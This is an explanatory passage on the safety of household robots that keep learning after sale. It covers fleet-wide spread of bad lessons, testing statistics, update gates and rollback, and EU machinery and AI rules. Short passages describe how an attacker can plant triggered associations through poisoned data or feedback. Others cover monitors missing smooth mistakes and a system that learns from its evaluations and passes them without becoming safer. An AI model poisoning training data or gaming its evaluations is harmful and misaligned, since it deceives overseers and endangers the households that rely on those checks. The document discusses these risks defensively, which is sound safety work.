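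None of these experiments used a physical robot, and it is unclear how much they apply to large pretrained models. Loss of plasticity sometimes appears only after many tasks in sequence, but Hu and colleagues' longest test, with 30 tasks, measured how well their models remembered old tasks, not how well they learned new ones. Engineers could check for this loss by training copies of the robot's current and original networks on the same new recordings. If the current network learns more slowly each month, the robot is losing its ability to learn, even if its daily success rate is still high.

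### Bad lessons in a fleet

Pooling experience helps with rare events, because a hundred robots encounter more of them than one does. But it also lets a mistake from one household spread to the robots in all the others.

Suppose 100 homes share a policy, and each robot makes 60 attempts a day. In one home, a dog lies in the robot's path ten times a day. It always gets up in time, so its owner praises the robot each time for driving on. In the other 99 homes, robots find an animal or a person lying in their way once in 10,000 attempts, or about 0.6 times a day in total. The dog's home supplies 1% of the fleet's data but 94% of its examples of what to do in this situation. After the next update, a robot in another home may drive on when a baby is lying on the floor.

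The owner meant no harm, but an attacker could use the same weakness. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys such risks, including false training data, false feedback and corrupted memories. It describes how an association planted by an attacker can survive training and ordinary tests, take effect only when a certain object or scene appears, and then re-enter the training data as normal experience.

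This last step makes the damage hard to undo. By the time the operator traces the problem to the dog's owner, robots in other homes have also driven towards dogs. Most of those dogs got up too, so the recordings count as successes. Deleting the first home's data would leave these recordings in place, much as the eraser robot's later data preserved its early preference.

Liu and colleagues' survey describes defences that include recording where each piece of data came from, auditing feedback before it changes a policy, and checking movements before the robot makes them. Liu and colleagues warn that a check based on a learned model can also fail, because a corrupted model may predict that a dangerous movement is safe. An operator could cap how much any one household can influence the policy in a given situation. That would have limited the spread of the lesson about the dog, but it would weaken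 the lessons from the only home with a wheelchair user.

If a robot learns a bad behaviour, engineers can restore an earlier policy or try to remove the behaviour from the current one. *VLA-Forget* (2026) tries removal on a pretrained robot model, retraining selected parts to break a particular link between an instruction and an unsafe action. This suppressed the unsafe behaviour while preserving most other abilities. More aggressive settings suppressed it slightly more but noticeably harmed the other abilities. Engineers would also have to remove the bad examples from a fleet's stored recordings, or the next update could teach the behaviour again.

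Very little of this is backed by evidence from robots that keep learning. Pathak and Krishna's log of who taught what comes closest, but they tested it only in simulation. Liu and colleagues' work is a survey, and *VLA-Forget* repairs a model after training. An operator could run a more direct test by giving one robot in a small fleet corrections that teach it a harmless bad habit, such as putting cups away upside down. The operator would then count how many updates it takes for the habit to reach the other robots, and how many more it takes to get rid of it.

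## Evidence of safety for a robot that keeps changing

After a fleet operator removes a bad lesson, such as driving on when a dog is in the way, someone still has to check whether the robots are safe. Engineers can test a fixed policy once and rely on the result as long as the robot and its surroundings stay much the same. A robot that keeps learning may have a new policy before they finish testing.

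### How a test result goes out of date

The argument that continual learning undermines safety tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test supports claims about the policy that engineers tested, in conditions like those of the test.
2. Continual learning replaces that policy with another.
3. Nothing guarantees that the new policy acts like the old one in the situations that matter for safety.
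4. Each update therefore weakens the evidence from the old test.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes this argument about language models. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Users later object to its refusals, many for legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns to give way. Six months later, the evaluators' report no longer describes how the assistant behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

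Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Training on mugs can also change how a robot handles wine glasses, so old tests with wine glasses may no longer be valid. For example, the two-weight gripping network described earlier doubled its grip on a wine glass after a month of training on correct data about heavy mugs.

One reply is to limit how much the policy may change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about language-model agents, argues that the risks are much more severe when a system can drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. A limit can preserve a safety claim exactly, but only if it is very strict. Suppose that in every situation, the new policy makes a different choice from the old one with a probability of at most ε. Then

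rise in failure rate ≤ number of choices per attempt × ε.

A five-minute task with one choice per second has 300 choices. To guarantee that the failure rate rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points, ε, the limit on change per choice, must be about 1 in 300,000, which leaves the robot almost no room to improve. Most changes would do no harm, so the actual rise would usually be far smaller, but we can't conclude that from the limit alone. Limiting how far the network's weights move is easier to enforce but guarantees even less, because a small change in weights can greatly change how the robot grips.

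A fixed safety layer works better for some safety claims. If a separate controller caps the arm's speed near people at 0.3 metres per second, the cap holds whatever the policy learns, as long as the sensors and brakes still work as they did in the test. The layer can't support a claim such as "the robot never serves tea in a cup that held bleach", because that depends on what the policy has learned about cups.

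A company might also try to certify a robot's learning method instead of each policy the method produces, but the same method can give very different results. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, trained simulated robots on a two-armed task three times with identical settings. The best success rates in the three runs were 73.3%, 23.3% and 70.0%.

### Three thousand trials for every update

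If a policy fails in a share p of attempts, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, engineers need enough trials that a policy with p = 0.1% would get through them no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The table shows how this grows for rarer failures. The times are for 16 robots running continuously at five minutes per trial, and exclude time spent resetting scenes.

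| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time for 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1.6 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15.6 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 6.5 days |
| 1 in 35 million | about 105 million | about 62 years |

As calculated earlier, the last rate would keep a 16-robot fleet's chance of doing harm below 1% for a year. No company could demonstrate that rate by trials alone, even for a policy that never changed.

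A policy that fails in only 0.05% of attempts, half the permitted rate, can also fail the test, because it has just a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If it fails once, engineers need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

Frequent testing also lets some bad policies through. Suppose an operator tests a new policy every night for a year, and each one fails in exactly 0.1% of attempts. About 18 of the 365 would pass by luck, and the operator would release them.

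An operator who wants nightly updates would need 32 robots running only tests for eight hours every night. Wang and colleagues updated their fleet far too often for even that testing schedule. Simulated trials are much cheaper, but they provide direct evidence only about the simulated kitchen. For robots that work near people, the most sensible compromise is probably to collect experience continuously and release updates in batches, perhaps once a month, after a proper test. This sacrifices some of the speed that makes learning on the job attractive.

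### Cheaper checks

Companies can combine several cheaper checks, which find faults at different times.

| Check | When it can find a fault | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Before release | A hazard that nobody put on the list |
| Staged release | After a few homes have the update | A hazard too rare to occur in those homes |
| Runtime monitoring | During an attempt | A mistake that looks like normal work |
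| Rollback | After results have dropped | A drop too small to trigger it |

A *regression test* repeats situations that earlier versions handled well. These tests are especially efficient for rare hazards. If a child's hand appears once in 10,000 attempts, ten staged scenes with a dummy hand contain as many hands as 100,000 ordinary attempts. Ten scenes can't establish a low failure rate, but they would show if the robot had stopped reacting to hands at all. The operator has to keep recordings of the tests out of the training data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

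In a *staged release*, a few robots get the new policy before the others. If five robots each make 60 attempts a day, they complete 2,100 attempts in a week and have only a 19% chance of encountering that hand at least once. A week is long enough to show that a robot has started dropping cups, but the families in the five homes bear the risk.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes runtime monitors that check a working robot for inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress on its task, without needing examples of failure. These monitors are suited to catching a robot that hesitates over an unfamiliar cup, but they might miss one that has learned to open the wrong drawer smoothly every time, because its behaviour could look consistent. Engineers would probably also have to recalibrate the monitors after updates, since a new policy may move the robot differently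 even when nothing is wrong.

### A gate and a rollback in simulation

Qin and colleagues measured what two of these checks catch and what drawbacks they have. Their system keeps each skill as a separate module with a version number, while the planner that chooses between modules stays fixed. When the robot's behaviour changes, engineers therefore know which version was running, but the change may still be due to chance or to a change in the surroundings.

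The researchers trained four modules to put a peg in a hole with two simulated arms. In each of four runs, they damaged three of the 13 updates by adding random noise to the modules' weights. They compared three ways of handling updates, including a gate and rollback. The *gate* ran the new and current versions 30 times each and released the new one only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower than the current one's. *Rollback* released every update and restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

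| Release rule | Damaged updates | Average drop in reward at a damaged update | Cost or false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | All 12 took effect | 14.5% | – |
| Gate | Stopped all 12 | None | Rejected 22.5% of undamaged updates |
| Rollback | Reversed 9 of 12 | 17.6% | No false alarms |

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the gate's perfect record means little, because they made the damage large enough for it to detect. Its rejections of undamaged updates are more informative. It rejected none in two runs, but 40% and 50% in the other two. Nobody knows how many of those would have improved the robot. Rollback's three misses all came from one run, in which reward dropped by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, less than the 15% needed to trigger it. In a separate test with milder damage, rollback never triggered, although average reward fell by up to 12.7%.

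Both rules compare a new version only with recent ones, so they can miss a slow decline. Suppose every update lowers the reward by 7%. Each new version is within 10% of the current one, so the gate accepts it. The median of the last three rounds is the reward from two updates ago. The new reward is 13.5% below that (0.93² ≈ 0.865), which is too small a drop to trigger rollback. After ten updates, the reward has fallen to 48% of its original level. Also comparing every candidate with the original version would catch the decline by the second update.

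Thirty trials also can't rule out rare failures. Even if all 30 succeed, engineers can only be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. This kind of gate only checks whether the robot still does its job, so the operator still needs staged tests for the child's hand.

Qin and colleagues also built a fixed safety layer, which shows that such a layer can look successful while making a robot useless. On five one-armed tasks it removed 98% to 100% of rule violations. But someone had put a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and the layer replaced at least 75% of the robot's commands with zeros on every task. No attempt succeeded with the layer on. Five of the six tasks had no successes without it either, so the blocked commands are better evidence of the fault than the success rates. On the two-armed task the layer removed only 34.9% of violations, because it checked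 the position of just one arm. The original evaluation did not reveal these problems because it counted violations and not completed tasks.

In the study, four modules took turns on a fixed schedule, and one often undid what another had finished. Their best success rate was 3.3% in every run, compared with an average of 95% for a single policy with the same amount of practice. The study therefore doesn't show that dividing a robot's abilities into modules improves its work. The argument for modules is that engineers can test and replace one skill without changing the others.

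### What rollback can't restore

Restoring an old version brings back the weights exactly, but as Qin and colleagues point out, how well those weights work depends on surroundings that may have changed since the robot learned them. Restoring the weights doesn't repair a broken vase, and a policy that the robot learned with new fingers has to work with worn ones. An operator who restores last year's policy because it passed last year's tests is relying on tests of the robot's body as it was then.

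Changes in people's habits can make a rollback dangerous. Suppose version 1 keeps 0.8 metres from people at full speed. It passes its tests because the adults in the home slow down near the robot, so it needs only 0.65 metres to stop in time. Version 2 keeps 1.3 metres away, and after a few months the adults stop slowing down. Then version 2 starts dropping plates, so the operator restores version 1. By the earlier calculation, the robot now needs 1.19 metres to stop in time, so version 1 is no longer safe at 0.8 metres, even though it hasn't changed since it passed its tests.

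An operator should therefore treat a rollback as another update and retest the old version on the current robot, with the people who use it now. When the fault is urgent, stopping or slowing the robot is safer than running the old version without retesting it.

### European law on machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to take part in assessing any system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. This would cover a learned detector that stops the robot when a person comes close, but not a learned policy for carrying cups if a separate system handles safety.

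Several of the regulation's other requirements bear directly on learning after sale:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, where this could create a hazard.
- A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
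- People must be able to correct such a machine at all times.
- The machine must be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year.

This is a legal version of a fixed limit within which the robot may learn. It works well for a factory arm with one job and a marked workspace. But a household robot's "defined task" could include almost any kitchen work, so the limit would rule out very little.

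The regulation also defines a *substantial modification* as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates or increases a risk serious enough to need new protective measures. If a fleet learns from one household's dog to keep driving when someone is in the way, the manufacturer planned for the robots to learn but presumably did not foresee this behavior. The definition doesn't make clear whether to judge the change by the planned learning or by the unforeseen behavior.

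The European Union's regulation also excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, as well as household appliances that the EU's low-voltage rules already cover. Whether the regulation applies to a kitchen robot may therefore depend on the robot's electrical design.

Experts also differ over what "self-evolving" means. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes a reading that covers any system shaped by machine learning, even if the system stops learning before it is sold. On that reading, most machine-learning components would probably need to meet the stricter requirements. The law would then treat a fixed detector much like one that changes every night, though "self-evolving behaviour" describes the changing detector much better.

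The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is more specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, the Act also imposes a duty to reduce feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. The grasping robot that came to prefer erasers is a small example.

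In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the change as a late proposal that long remained contentious. Manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

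*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of AI Act provisions that the new requirements have to reflect. The list includes the section with the duty on feedback loops, and the articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. It doesn't include Article 43, which has the clearest rule on planned learning, so that rule may not carry over to robots. For up to 18 months after January 2027, robots may also be covered by neither the old AI rules nor the new ones.

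Technical standards give engineers more detailed requirements. ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation, but not robots in homes. The organisation expects to publish a standard for humanoids by mid-2028, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Its expert panel is examining what happens when a humanoid loses its balance. Cutting the power makes most machines safe, but a humanoid can fall on someone when it loses power, and some weigh nearly 200 pounds. One German manufacturer has designed its robot to try to recover its balance and, if that fails, to collapse onto itself.

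### Humanoid accidents and what reports leave out

The same Mint report mentions two recent mishaps, in which one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Humanoid makers told the newspaper they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid. The report gives no cause for either mishap, so it doesn't show whether continual learning played any part. A dancing robot is more likely to be following a preset routine than learning as it performs, but that is a guess.

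The clean record isn't strong evidence either. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that robots made by Agility Robotics, an American company, have worked for more than 65,000 hours. If nobody was seriously hurt in that time, Agility can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one serious injury per 21,700 hours, or roughly one per robot every 11 years at 2,000 hours a year. The company's earlier models also had to stay behind barriers. Its new Digit 5, announced in September 2026, has redesigned legs and is meant to work near people without barriers, relying on sensors and safety software, so the earlier hours are weak evidence of how safe it will be.

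To find out whether learning contributed to an accident, investigators would need records of:

- the policy version that was running, the version before it, and the time of the last update;
- the data that went into that update, including people's corrections;
- what the robot sensed, what the policy commanded, and whether a safety layer changed the command;
- the condition of the robot's joints, sensors and brakes;
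- how the people nearby usually behaved around the robot, and whether that had changed.

They could then run both versions many times on the recorded sensor data. If the old version brakes in 98 runs out of 100 and the new one in 40, the update probably contributed. If both versions brake but the real robot didn't, the cause is more likely a worn brake or a fault between the policy and the motors. If neither brakes, the fault was there before the update. The replay is reliable only until the two versions would have acted differently, because after that the person would have reacted differently too.

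Current law requires only some of these records. The Machinery Regulation's five-year log covers safety software, so it may not include versions of an ordinary cup-carrying policy. The log is meant for national authorities to check that a machine complies, not for researchers to compare accidents. The AI Act's reporting duty, as the AI Act Explorer summarises it, covers serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to health or property. A kick that bruises a child would probably not count. Such minor events are far more common than deaths, and they could show that an update had made a fleet more dangerous before anyone was badly hurt.
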